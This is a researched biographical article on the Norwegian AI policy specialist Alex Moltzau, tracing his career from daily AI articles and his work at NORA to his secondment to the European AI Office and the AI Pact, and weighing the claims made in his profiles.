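# Alex Moltzau: from writing about AI in Norway to the European Commission's AI Office

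## Education, consulting and daily articles about AI

Alex Moltzau is a Norwegian specialist in artificial intelligence (AI) policy who has worked for a national research consortium, the European Commission and the Norwegian government. Few dates from his early career are firm. He was studying at the University of Oslo and consulting for KPMG Norway when he began a personal project to write one article about AI every day for 500 days. He later earned two master's degrees and coordinated policy and ethics at the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium (NORA). In June 2024 he joined the European AI Office in Brussels as a seconded national expert, an official whom a national administration lends temporarily to the Commission.

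By May 2026 Moltzau was back in Norway. *Alex Moltzau*, a profile from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes him as setting up KI Norge, the government's AI unit, inside the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir), and currently focusing on national computing capacity for AI. Kragh (2026), in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*, names Hans Christian Holte as director of KI Norge.

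Most of the biographical detail comes from short profiles on the websites of conferences, fellowships and expert groups. People usually supply such texts themselves, and the wording suggests that Moltzau did too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs expert groups on AI, has a profile titled *Alex Moltzau*. Both it and the Cambridge profile credit him with mapping Norwegian AI research and "doing the same for the Norwegian government". The shared phrase probably comes from one text, so the agreement between the profiles confirms little. Other documents tend to support the posts he held more than the results he achieved in them. For example, Digdir hosts slides on the AI Act that Moltzau signed as a policy officer in the AI Office.

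### The AI Act, the AI Office and Norway

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as the social scoring of citizens, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to decide who receives welfare benefits. For many other systems it requires little more than openness, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Makers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have separate duties. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products.

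National authorities enforce much of the Act, while the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the general-purpose models. According to the Commission, the Office can evaluate these models, require information and corrective measures from the companies that provide them, and apply sanctions. Its job also includes promoting trustworthy European AI. The Office has more than 125 staff in six units, and Moltzau worked in the regulation and compliance unit.

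Moltzau joined the AI Office "the day it went live", according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*. That places his start in June 2024, when the Office launched, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. The Commission had set up the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), an agreement in force since 1994 that extends most of the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A new EU law on the single market does not bind these countries automatically. A joint committee of the EU and the three countries first adds it to the agreement, sometimes with adaptations, and Norway then writes it into national law, with parliament's consent where the constitution requires it. Norway has no vote in the EU institutions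 that pass these laws, but its experts can take part while the Commission prepares them. Lending officials to the Commission is one of the more direct ways for Norway to be involved in that work.

In its speech *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, given to Japanese and Norwegian companies, the Norwegian government promised to adopt the AI Act "on Europe's timeline" so that Norwegian businesses would not be at a disadvantage. Norwegian firms that sell AI systems in the EU have to follow the Act in any case.

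### Two master's degrees

In a LinkedIn summary that the marketing service Taplio copied, Moltzau lists his work before he moved into regulation: a period as a marketing director, two years running a design agency, a co-working space, and the founding of YSI, an organisation for young people interested in sustainable business. The summary includes large numbers, such as a network of 10,000 "earthpreneurs" from more than 100 countries. These are his own figures, and there is no independent count to check them against. According to the summary, he became interested in sustainability before he decided to study social anthropology together with computer science.

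Oslo Big Data Day, a Norwegian data conference, introduced Moltzau in *Alex Moltzau . Associate at KPMG Norway* as a full-time student at the University of Oslo with a background in management, anthropology, political science and computer science. The introduction does not specify which of these subjects he had completed a degree in.

The first master's degree, an MSc in Social Data Science at the University of Copenhagen, fits the mixture well. Social data science uses computational methods to study social life, often through very large datasets. Queen Mary University of London's *Social Data Science* gives social media posts and mobile device data as typical material, and stresses that the questions and theories still come from fields like sociology, psychology and ethics. A student might use a program to sort a million posts by topic, then need an anthropologist's training to see what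 the topics mean to the people writing.

According to the OECD profile, Moltzau's thesis there mapped sustainable AI. The term can refer to AI that helps with environmental problems, for instance by forecasting how much power a wind farm will produce, or to whether AI is itself sustainable, given the resources needed to build and run it. In *Artificial intelligence power and sustainability*, Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe (2025) interpret the second question broadly. They count high carbon emissions among the ways in which AI is unsustainable, but also discrimination that stems from biased training data, surveillance, and the influencing of elections through messages aimed at small groups of voters. A map of the field on their terms would extend well beyond energy and emissions and include a large part of AI ethics. The OECD profile doesn't give the thesis's title or findings, so it is unclear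 how broadly Moltzau defined the field.

Moltzau's second degree was a European master's in Artificial Intelligence for Public Services (AI4GOV), which four technical universities teach together. The thesis was about the possible use of model cards in the public sector.

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained AI model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in a 2019 conference paper. The card records who built the model and when, what its makers intended it for, and which uses they advise against. It describes the data used to train and test the model and reports how well the model performs. Mitchell and her colleagues cared most about breaking down these results by group, such as age, sex or skin type, because a good average can hide a model that fails badly for some people. The card ends with ethical concerns and known weaknesses.

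If a welfare agency buys a model that flags benefit claims for extra checks, a caseworker or journalist could use the model's card to find out whether it wrongly flags immigrants more often than others, without needing access to the code. But the developer normally writes the card, so its accuracy depends on the developer being honest and keeping it up to date. The card also describes the model and not how people act on its flags, so a caseworker who follows every flag without checking the claim can still do harm, even if the model is well documented.

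### Consulting and voluntary work

Moltzau was already earning a living from consulting while at the University of Oslo. According to Oslo Big Data Day, this included a year at KPMG International Development Advisory Services, the part of the accounting and consulting firm that advises on development work abroad. The LinkedIn summary lists the job as associate in risk consulting, mainly for the United Nations and the Red Cross, with work on applications of AI and international development. Neither account connects these two areas or identifies individual projects, so they don't establish that Moltzau built or assessed AI for the Red Cross.

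At the time of the conference, Moltzau also ran a research community called AI Social Research, for which the organisers gave only the name, and headed a working group on climate and sustainability in NORDE. NORDE is the digital ethics council of the Norwegian Computer Society, an association for people who work in information technology. The working group covered the same subject as Moltzau's later Copenhagen thesis, and leading it is the first recorded sign of the committee work that filled much of the following years.

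### 500 days of AI

Moltzau set out to write one new article about artificial intelligence every day for 500 days. He presented the project at Oslo Big Data Day in a talk titled "500 days of Artificial Intelligence", when the count would have been approaching 300. His LinkedIn summary later refers to the 500 days as something he did, which implies that he finished. None of the profiles gives a start or end date.

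Moltzau published on Medium, a website where anyone can post an article without an editor's approval. Oslo Big Data Day's organisers said Medium had more than 60 million members and billed Moltzau as one of the site's top 50 writers about artificial intelligence. They did not say who compiled the ranking or what it measured. If it was based on the number of articles, it would reward Moltzau's practice of publishing daily more than the quality of the writing.

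The organisers highlighted that Moltzau had read "most of the national AI strategies on the planet" and had been trying to connect AI with the climate crisis. Social science, a third subject, appears in his studies, in the name of the research community and in the title of a November 2019 article, "AI, Social Data Science and the Climate Crisis".

National AI strategies were a timely subject because governments were publishing them in quick succession. The Norwegian government (2019) announced work on its own strategy in February 2019 and had published it by January 2020. These documents are public, free and long, and few people outside ministries read more than their own country's. Someone who reads dozens of them soon notices which promises recur everywhere and which are specific to one country. A daily deadline helps with this kind of reading. Each strategy can yield one or more articles,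 and the writer builds a working knowledge of the field in public, where others can correct it.

Writing an article every day limited the research that could go into each one. Moltzau was a full-time student with a consulting job, so he probably had a few hours at most for each article. That is enough time to read a document and report on it, or to try out a connection between two ideas, but not to interview the officials who wrote a strategy or return a year later to check whether the money in it was spent. A daily series like this is best regarded as a record of someone learning a subject. It makes good sense as preparation for a policy job, since much of such a job consists of reading other governments' documents quickly. As research, it would carry less weight than a handful of papers written more slowly.

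### Later writing

Moltzau kept writing on Medium after the student years. For one later article, Moltzau went through the Norwegian government's budget proposals for 2024 and found 85 references to AI. The trade outlet Datacenter Forum cited the count in *Norway Set to Announce New Minister for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence*. Every ministry mentioned AI except three: children and families; trade, industry and fisheries; and petroleum and energy.

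It is a neat piece of work for its size. Two of the three ministries with no mentions were responsible for the industries that earn Norway most of its export income, a gap worth pointing out. But a count of mentions measures only attention, since it treats a passing remark in an introduction the same as a funded programme. A reader would still have to go through the 85 passages one at a time to learn what the government meant to do.

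Moltzau wrote a short submission to the government's digitalisation strategy in a private capacity, *Innspill fra Alex Moltzau til Digitaliseringsstrategien* ("Input from Alex Moltzau to the Digitalisation Strategy"). Its single recommendation is that Norway immediately establish a clear national unit to coordinate AI in the public sector. The unit would support projects and help agencies learn from one another. Moltzau bases part of the case on working with Digdir on an overview of public-sector AI projects, and reports that the quality of its data was falling fast because such a list needs someone to maintain it.

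The submission also proposes that public bodies share algorithms as they share data. Its example is Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models, usually with a model card. The site held 417,435 models at the time of writing. Moltzau argues that a state that claims to be transparent must at least try to create a culture of sharing and a public discussion about how people make decisions together with algorithms. The thesis on model cards is related, because sharing a model helps other agencies only if they can tell what it is for and where it fails.

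Moltzau's strictest condition in the text is that the coordinating unit cannot both help agencies and issue fines. He doesn't explain why, but presumably an agency with a faulty system would avoid showing it to people who can punish it. However, a unit that can only ask depends on goodwill, and the decaying project list suggests that goodwill achieves little when agencies are busy. The EU chose differently for general-purpose models, giving the AI Office, which Moltzau joined in June 2024, both a duty to encourage and the power to sanction.

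## Policy and ethics work at Norway's AI research consortium

Moltzau coordinated policy and ethics at the research consortium NORA before moving to Brussels. NORA started at the end of 2018 with six universities and a research centre, according to the University of Bergen's *Partners*. By 2024 it had eight universities, five university colleges and five research institutes, according to the National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024).

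The OECD profile of Moltzau calls NORA "publicly owned", which is roughly right. Under its statutes, NORA sits legally under the University of Oslo, which employs the staff, and is not a separate legal entity. The partners meet once a year as owners, elect the board and set the membership fees that provide most of the income. Most partners are public institutions, but BI, a private business school, also joined.

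The statutes also give NORA the political task of serving as a resource on AI for the Norwegian authorities and working for a stronger national commitment to AI research. The job of policy coordinator there therefore combined advising the government with advocating for the institutions that paid the coordinator's salary.

Moltzau worked full-time on policy, ethics and international partnerships at NORA, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's 2025 profile. One example of this kind of work is a policy paper that NORA drafted with counterparts from Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands. Access Partnership's *Norway is building its AI capabilities to align with its neighbours* lists the paper's twelve recommendations, which include a language data strategy for the region and a NOK 100 million fund for industrial AI and robotics. The summary does not mention Moltzau, so it is unclear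 what part, if any, he had in the paper.

None of the profiles says when Moltzau started at NORA. In June 2025 he spoke of five years with Norway's research community before the AI Office, which would put the start around the middle of 2019. But during the 500 days project he was a full-time student in Oslo and had consulted for KPMG, and he did the Copenhagen degree after that. Five years of full-time work at NORA would be hard to fit around those studies. The five years make more sense if they include part-time work while he was studying, or if "research community" means more than NORA.

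### Listing Norway's AI projects

Moltzau worked on two lists, one of AI research labs and projects across Norway and one of AI in government. The first suited NORA, which according to the University of Bergen had been tasked from the beginning with maintaining a website with an overview of its partners' work.

The National Audit Office of Norway confirms that NORA started the government list and later worked on it with Digdir. This is consistent with Moltzau's own account of working on the list with Digdir. Digdir published the list in the national data catalogue, a website where public bodies describe the data they hold.

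The OECD's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* analyses a March 2023 version of the list, with 178 projects from 58 organisations. The list had fields for each project's owner, type of owner, responsible ministry and status, and for whether the organisation was developing its own model. The National Library, the postal service and Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, had 13 projects each. Health was the largest area, with 55 projects.

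Many of the entries were incomplete. Of the 178 projects, 139 had no information on whether the system was in use, still in development or abandoned, and 58 had none on whether the organisation had built its own model.

The entries also described very different things. In *A.I. in Ruter*, Imam (2023), Ruter's head of data and AI, showed the company's initiatives on a slide about the list. Some are recognisable products, such as predicting how full a bus will be. Others are closer to themes, such as "explainable AI", and one is the Data Protection Authority's sandbox, which gives selected projects free guidance on privacy law. Counting each of these as one project makes the total hard to interpret.

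In the National Audit Office of Norway's own survey, agencies under the Ministry of Finance reported 66 AI systems for the period from 2018 to spring 2023, while the list had six. For education and research, the figures were 81 and 13. Part of the gap exists because the auditors counted even simple software bots as AI, but its size suggests that many agencies never sent anything in.

Moltzau later warned that the quality of the data was falling quickly. Entries go out of date when a pilot ends or a supplier changes, and the person who filled them in may have moved to another job, so someone has to call the agency and ask. The auditors found in 2024 that the list was incomplete and that there were no plans to update it systematically. The number of projects is also uncertain. In November 2023 Imam put it at 135 projects from 47 organisations, well below the OECD's figure for March. Entries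 may have disappeared, or Imam may have used an older count.

The list was useful despite its gaps. The auditors said the ministry responsible for digitalisation had no overview of AI use in central government, and the OECD called the list a first step towards a public register of algorithms. Outsiders can inspect it better than any other work the profiles credit to Moltzau's years at NORA.

### The AI billion and the health plan

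Norway's largest research programme on AI is known as the "AI billion". According to the University of Bergen's *Billion investment in artificial intelligence*, the government announced it on 7 September 2023 and promised at least one billion kroner (about 90 million US dollars) over five years. The University of Bergen's *Nasjonal satsing på kunstig intelligens* (2024) lists the three kinds of research the money was for: the effects of AI and other digital technology on society, the technologies themselves, and their use for innovation in business, government and research.

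The board of the Research Council of Norway then chose to concentrate the money in four to six interdisciplinary centres, each running for five years, within a limit of NOK 850 million (Forskningsrådet, *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens*, 2024). The council ended up with six, including SURE-AI, which is at the research laboratory Simula and works on sustainable and ethical AI. In *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026*, the research minister, Aasland (2026), put the allocation to the national centres at NOK 1.3 billion.

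In 2025 the Centre for Science and Policy described Moltzau as "part of bringing to life" the investment. In a later profile, the Centre gave him a larger role, writing that he helped to initiate it "through active policy work across the AI community and government". Neither profile mentions a meeting, a paper or an official who took up a proposal.

There is good evidence that NORA wanted something like the AI billion. In July 2022 its chief executive, Pettersen (2022), pointed out in *Summer Time and the Living is Easy* that Sweden and Denmark were putting large sums into AI research and that Norway had seen nothing similar. A Swedish foundation had just added 725 million Swedish kronor to a single programme. The government announced the AI billion fourteen months later. As NORA's policy coordinator, Moltzau very likely worked on this campaign. It is less clear whether the campaign influenced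 the government, since a new technology was getting heavy news coverage in 2023 and many others were also asking for money.

The later Cambridge profile's claim that Moltzau helped initiate the policy work behind Norway's national plan for AI in health care is harder to assess. The National Audit Office of Norway notes that the health ministry's yearly letters of instruction to the Directorate of Health for 2020 to 2024 included a national coordination project called "Better use of artificial intelligence". The project was part of the follow-up to the government's hospital plan for 2020–2023.

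Official work on AI in health was under way early in Moltzau's time with the research community, possibly before he had a full-time post at NORA. He may well have contributed to later work, and according to the OECD profile, he followed the move from general AI policy to specialised rules, particularly in health care. A claim that he "initiated" the work would need a more specific account of what he started.

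### The agreement with the United States

In the first half of 2022, the U.S. Department of Energy and the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research signed a memorandum of understanding on AI and its use in science, climate, energy and health. The Department of Energy runs many of the largest American research laboratories and their supercomputers, which makes it a suitable partner for AI research. The memorandum covers researcher exchanges, joint courses, computing power and access to data. It is not legally binding and provides no funding, and each side normally pays its own costs.

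The memorandum provides for a joint working group to choose priorities, propose a work programme and report each year. The first large meeting took place at the Norwegian embassy in Washington in June 2022. Participants agreed on 17 points for follow-up, including drug discovery and sharing models, and assigned people from both countries to each, according to the University of Bergen's *UiB AI at USA-Norway Artificial Intelligence Joint Working Meeting*.

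Pettersen wrote that NORA had helped establish the collaboration, and the meeting's programme, *USA-Norway Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists him as a speaker. Moltzau is not listed, but the programme includes only speakers and moderators.

According to the OECD profile, Moltzau joined the committee that managed the agreement under the Norwegian ministry "last year". The memorandum dates from 2022, and he was still at NORA when the profile appeared, so he probably joined in 2022 or 2023. According to the 2025 Cambridge profile, he also organised bilateral meetings, which is believable and modest work for a coordinator, and contributed to "the process of the bilateral agreement". That phrase could mean negotiating the text or carrying it out. Carrying it out is more likely, because the committee he joined already had an agreement to manage.

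The U.S. Department of Energy's online record of the *Memorandum of Understanding* now gives its status as expired.

### Nordic and OECD expert groups

Moltzau's membership of the Nordic Ethical AI Expert Group is the easiest of these roles to confirm. Nordic Innovation, an organisation under the Nordic Council of Ministers, set up the group, and its *Nordic Ethical AI Expert Group* lists him among the 23 members as "Senior AI Policy Advisor, NORA". The others came from universities, civil society and companies such as IKEA and H&M. One was Gry Hasselbalch, whose broad definition of sustainable AI overlaps with the subject of Moltzau's first thesis.

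The group recommended a joint Nordic strategy for ethical AI, an accompanying Nordic centre, and coordinated work on large language models for the Nordic languages. It also wanted better skills in the population and more openness about the sustainability of AI. Governments did not have to adopt these proposals, but Nordic Innovation hoped they would feed into the national strategies that four of the five countries were updating at the time.

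The 2025 Cambridge profile describes the group's paper as "informing the Prime Ministers of the Nordic countries". Nordic Innovation's own account mentions that the five prime ministers had signed a declaration on digital resilience in October 2023, but not that they asked for the paper or used it. It also does not specify which of the 23 members made which recommendations, so it is unclear which ideas were Moltzau's.

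The OECD lists Moltzau under academia as a member of its Expert Group on Compute and Climate. "Compute" is the processing power that AI systems need. The listing is good evidence of membership because the OECD runs the group, but it doesn't link him to any particular report or finding.

### A single recommendation to the government

Moltzau's personal submission to the national digitalisation strategy is undated but probably from late 2023. *Innspill til ny digitaliseringsstrategi*, Knox and Jahr's submission to the same process, contains an email link stamped 30 November 2023. Because Moltzau wrote as a private individual, his submission is better evidence of his views than anything NORA published.

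Moltzau named Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence and the American government's AI.gov as examples of the coordinating unit he recommended. He credited both with keeping an overview across government and coordinating activities.

Less than a year later, the National Audit Office of Norway reached a similar conclusion, which supports Moltzau's call for a unit. It called Norway's coordination on AI inadequate and found that sharing information was not enough to fix it. Norway had had a working group on AI across the ministries since 2018, but it mostly exchanged information. Digdir's only task under the national AI strategy had been to write a guide, and the guide contained little concrete advice.

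Moltzau's condition that the unit must not issue fines encourages agencies to be open about faulty systems. It also protects the regulator's independence by keeping advice and fines apart. An official who helped an agency design a system will find it awkward to fine the agency for that design later, and the agency will have a good defence.

Norway already had an example of the opposite arrangement in its Data Protection Authority, which enforces privacy law, can issue fines, and since 2020 has also run the sandbox that Ruter's slide mentions. The threat of fines did not keep everyone away, as the OECD counted 12 ongoing or finished projects by late 2023. Ruter, one of the organisations with the most AI projects in the country, was apparently willing to show one to the regulator.

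The sandbox had mixed results. Only five central government projects had taken part by the time of the audit. There were relatively few applicants, and the authority had no capacity for more. One agency left without an answer to its question. Another was satisfied but ran into larger legal questions that the sandbox could not settle. The auditors did find that the authority learned from the projects, which is the main argument for letting a supervisor advise. It sees systems while the developers can still change them, and it finds out where the law is unclear before it has to punish anyone. But it was difficult to pass these lessons on to agencies that had not taken part.

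Fear of fines may explain some of the low interest, but the auditors did not report it as a cause. They did find uncertainty about the law. Around 40 per cent of their survey respondents said it was difficult to protect privacy when developing AI. A coordinating unit can give only limited help with this, because its view of what is legal doesn't bind the regulator. An agency that wants to know whether it may train a model on benefit records needs an answer from the regulator, which could later object. Even that is sometimes not enough. In January 2022 the Data Protection Authority told Nav, the welfare agency, that its legal basis for using personal data was unclear, and the problem was still unsolved when the auditors reported.

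Moltzau's rule therefore works well for the unit he proposed and less well as a general principle. The unit could collect projects, share models and spread lessons from the sandbox, all of which are easier without the power to fine. Regulators would still have to give advice on the law they enforce. In *Generative artificial intelligence in Norway*, an expert group at the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) proposed a compatible division of labour in which regulators in each sector would enforce the AI Act in their own fields, with one of them acting as a strong coordinator.

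## Secondment to the European AI Office and the AI Pact

### A Norwegian official in the Commission

The EU institutions reserve their posts for citizens of member states, so Norwegians can normally work at the European Commission only on secondment. According to the Norwegian government's 2024 review of the EEA agreement, about 1,000 seconded national experts work for the Commission, and Norway had 31 there in February 2024.

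A seconded national expert works in a Commission department but remains employed by their home employer. Under the secondment rules in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008* (2008), the home employer keeps paying the expert's salary and remains responsible for social security and pension. A first posting lasts between six months and two years, and the Commission can extend it to four years, or exceptionally to six. A permanent official has no such end date and receives a Commission salary.

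Experts also have less authority than permanent officials. They assist Commission staff and cannot do middle or senior management work, even when standing in for their boss. They normally attend outside meetings only as observers or in a delegation led by an official. They cannot negotiate for the Commission on their own, and only the Commission can approve their work and sign the resulting documents. So when a profile of Moltzau, such as the Centre for Science and Policy's, says that he "leads work" on a subject, he may well have coordinated it, but others made the decisions.

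Experts must act solely in the EU's interests and take no instructions from any government, including the one that pays them. The policy analyst Folkman interviewed 21 current and former Norwegian experts in spring 2025 for *Hvor godt fungerer ordningen med nasjonale eksperter i Europakommisjonen?* ("How Well Does the Scheme for National Experts in the European Commission Work?"). None reported pressure from home to lobby. Most saw their influence mainly as reminding colleagues that the EEA countries exist and getting those countries included in the relevant documents, though a few argued for Norwegian positions in internal discussions. Contact with the authorities at home ranged from weekly to a couple of times a year. Nearly all the serving experts worried about whether their employers would use what they had learned.

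The Ministry of Digitalisation and Governance seconded Moltzau, according to the Centre for Science and Policy. The European Free Trade Association (EFTA) includes him in its public list of national experts, under the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy (DG CONNECT), which houses the AI Office. The list is good independent evidence of the posting. It describes him as an "in-kind" expert, whose work counts towards what Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein contribute each year to the EU's administrative costs. The Commission recruits for these posts through EFTA. In one case, a Commission official asked the EFTA Secretariat to forward a vacancy to the ministries and accepted only applications returned through the same channel (Laplatte, 2020).

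It is less clear how Moltzau met the requirement that an expert must have worked for the sending employer for at least 12 months, because he came from NORA, whose staff the University of Oslo employs. The Commission can make exceptions for universities and research organisations. Norwegian authorities have also hired people specifically for a posting. A 2014 advertisement on the job site Jobbnorge offered a two-year contract in the same directorate-general, with Norway paying and the Commission giving the instructions. The later Cambridge profile mentions a "foreign service contract from Norway", which sounds like a similar arrangement.

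A speaker profile in ADAPT's *A Dialogue on AI and Data Governance When the World is Watching* (2025) also states that Moltzau joined on the Office's first day, in June 2024. Its wording is almost identical to the Cambridge text, so it adds little evidence. If the statement is right, he joined before most of the other national experts, since the European Commission was still recruiting 20 of them for the "newly launched" Office, with applications open until 25 July 2024.

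Moltzau's European AI Office slides for a Norwegian audience, titled *EU AI Act*, also place him in the regulation and compliance unit. EFTA lists his field as "Artificial Intelligence Policy Development and Coordination", which may be an older name for the unit or the title of the original vacancy.

### The size of the Office

The Office grew quickly while Moltzau was there. On 26 June 2025 he said it had 97 staff and aimed to reach 140 by the end of the year, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). That autumn, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff and plans to add another 35 before the new year.

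Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The Office therefore reached its target, but possibly months late. The Commission's *European AI Office* still gave the autumn figure in May 2026, though the page may have been out of date.

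Transformer blamed slow procedures, the citizenship rule, pressure to balance nationalities, and pay. Recent postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, far less than the leading AI companies pay. Britain's AI Security Institute, which can hire almost any nationality for many technical jobs, had around 250 people in August 2025. Secondment avoids some of these obstacles, since the home government pays and the citizenship rule does not exclude Norwegians. But experts leave after a few years and take their knowledge with them.

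The safety unit had no head when Transformer wrote, but the Commission has since filled the post, according to MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027, if the budget allows. Even if it filled them all, the whole Office would have fewer than the 200 people whom Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted for the compliance and safety units alone.

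### What the AI Pact asks of companies

One of Moltzau's first tasks in Brussels was to work on the AI Pact, the Commission's scheme to get organisations to prepare for the AI Act before its obligations apply to them. One part of the Pact is a network open to companies, civil servants, academics and others, whose members attend webinars and exchange advice on complying with the Act. The other is a set of voluntary pledges for companies that provide or use AI systems.

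According to the European Commission, a company that signs the pledges promises at least three things:

- to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI and work towards complying with the Act
- to identify which of its AI systems the Act is likely to treat as high-risk
- to improve its staff's understanding of AI

The company also lists concrete actions, planned or under way, with a timetable. A bank, for example, might review the software it uses to assess loan applicants and screen job candidates to work out which programs will need documentation and human oversight. More than half of the signatories took on extra commitments, such as labelling deepfakes.

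The Commission first called for expressions of interest in November 2023, and some 700 companies responded, according to Euronews (2024). The AI Office drafted the pledges and revised them after comments from the network. On 25 September 2024 the Commission announced the first signatories, from industries including banking, health care and aeronautics (European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024)). They numbered 115, according to Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, about a sixth of the number that had responded.

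According to the later profile from the Centre for Science and Policy, Moltzau "put together the AI Pact", working directly with the responsible commissioner's team. But the call for interest went out about seven months before he arrived. The 2025 profile credits him more narrowly with gathering the signatories, which fits the work that remained between June and September 2024. That was still a sizeable job, since someone had to turn hundreds of expressions of interest into signatures in about three months.

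The Commission states that the pledges are not legally binding, so a company that breaks one faces no legal penalty. The Commission invited signatories to report publicly on their progress at an event on 15 December 2025, a year after they had published their commitments. A company with nothing to report could presumably stay away. A company that breaks its pledge mainly risks its reputation, and only if someone outside compares the pledge with what the company did. Once a duty in the AI Act applies, though, a company has to meet it whether or not it signed a pledge.

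### Who signed and who stayed out

By the time Moltzau left, the Pact had more than 3,200 members and more than 230 companies had signed pledges, according to the later Cambridge profile. Both figures match the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*. Membership is a much weaker measure than pledges, because anyone can join the network without promising anything.

About 63 per cent of the signatories are from the EU and 23 per cent from the United States. At least four are large Norwegian companies: Equinor, Telenor, DNV and the insurer Gjensidige. The Commission reports that every signatory has "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments. This is a weak standard, since a company could meet it by setting up a working group, and the Commission does not say how many have fulfilled the commitments.

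The Cambridge profile names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Aleph Alpha and Infosys as participants. All except Anthropic are on the Commission's list of signatories. The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* also lists Anthropic among the notable absentees at the launch. The discrepancy may come from confusing the pledges with the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a separate document that Anthropic had signed by September 2025, according to Transformer. Alternatively, Anthropic may have joined the network without signing a pledge.

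The most common criticism of the Pact in 2024 was that giants such as Meta, Apple and Mistral had not signed it. Eunews argued that their absence was a bad sign for the effectiveness of European standards. The Commission replied that the Pact was voluntary and helped companies plan work they would have to do anyway. It also expected more companies to sign, and the number of signatories has since doubled. Meta said it might join later, but none of the three is on the list.

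The Commission's reply is reasonable but limited. A voluntary scheme mostly attracts companies that already intend to comply, and it can help them do so earlier and with fewer mistakes, but it does little about the others. The head start was also short for AI literacy, because the Act's requirement took effect on 2 February 2025, barely four months after the first signatures. The pledge to look for high-risk systems was more useful, because the rules for those systems were not due until August 2026 at the earliest.

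The Pact also gave companies a way to send feedback to the Commission. The Commission lists among the Pact's achievements that this feedback informed the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposal to simplify the AI Act. Rules that companies have tried out in practice are likely to work better. A sceptic might add that the Pact also gave companies preparing for the law a chance to make it less demanding.

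### Questions for Cambridge

On 10 and 11 March 2025, Moltzau visited Cambridge as a policy fellow of the Centre for Science and Policy, which arranges meetings where officials can question researchers. His schedule included ten of these meetings. Among others, he met Catherine Barnard, a professor of EU law, Jennifer Cobbe, who works on law and technology, and Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research.

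Moltzau brought six questions, two of them about regulatory sandboxes. Another two concerned the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcing the AI Act. He asked how researchers and policymakers would come to discuss the panel's warnings about risky models, and whether the panel would focus mostly on general-purpose models at the expense of the narrower high-risk systems that matter to member states. He also asked how the AI Office was addressing environmental concerns in the detailed rules under the Act, and what could be learned from how the Commission's departments handle science and policy. The environmental question continues an interest that goes back to his student articles. The Centre published the questions without answers, so the visit is better evidence of his interests than of any influence he had.

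### Regulation, innovation and computing power

Three months later Moltzau spoke in a personal capacity at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting on internet policy, in a session that launched a roadmap for AI policy research. He called the supposed opposition between innovation and regulation almost comical and argued that well-applied regulation produces better innovation for citizens. This was also the Office's public position. IAPP's *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session* reports that the Office's head, Lucilla Sioli, has described the AI Act as "not opposed to innovation".

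Eltjo Poort, a vice president at the IT services company CGI, supported the argument from the business side. He told the session that organisations with clear guidance innovate faster because they don't have to keep wondering whether they are breaking the law. CGI was one of the first signatories of the AI Pact and sells advice on using AI, so it has some interest in the subject. Poort's argument is also about the clarity of rules, and clear rules can still be expensive to follow.

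Poort then objected to one of the Act's clearest rules, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). Developers of such models have extra duties. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Poort thought rules based on such counts were hard to maintain when the technology changes so quickly, and preferred policy at the level of principles.

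Moltzau answered by comparing the threshold to a speed limit. Models above a certain size may face other requirements, but they aren't forbidden. He also conceded that the Office had not figured everything out.

The comparison answers the complaint that the threshold stops innovation, but Poort had a different complaint. A car at 80 kilometres an hour is about as dangerous as it was ten years ago, while a given amount of computing produces a more capable model each year as training methods improve, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more models that deserve attention. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold, but it has to keep doing so. However, Poort also asked for practical guardrails, and the threshold is very practical because developers can estimate their computing before training starts. He acknowledged that his two wishes seemed paradoxical.

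### Researchers in the enforcement of the Act

The scientific panel covers part of this gap. Moltzau explained that it can raise "qualified alerts" about general-purpose models that do not immediately meet the explicit criteria, which helps the Office notice risky models below the threshold. The Commission then decides how to respond. The call for panel members was open at the time. Eighty per cent were to come from EU or EFTA countries, and the other places were open to experts from elsewhere.

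His other example was the code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. About 1,000 organisations and individuals took part in drafting it, many of them researchers, and most of the chairs had research backgrounds. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, according to Transformer. Researchers had a real chance to influence the code, especially as chairs, but the number of participants alone is weak evidence of how much they did, because companies and campaign groups were commenting on the same drafts.

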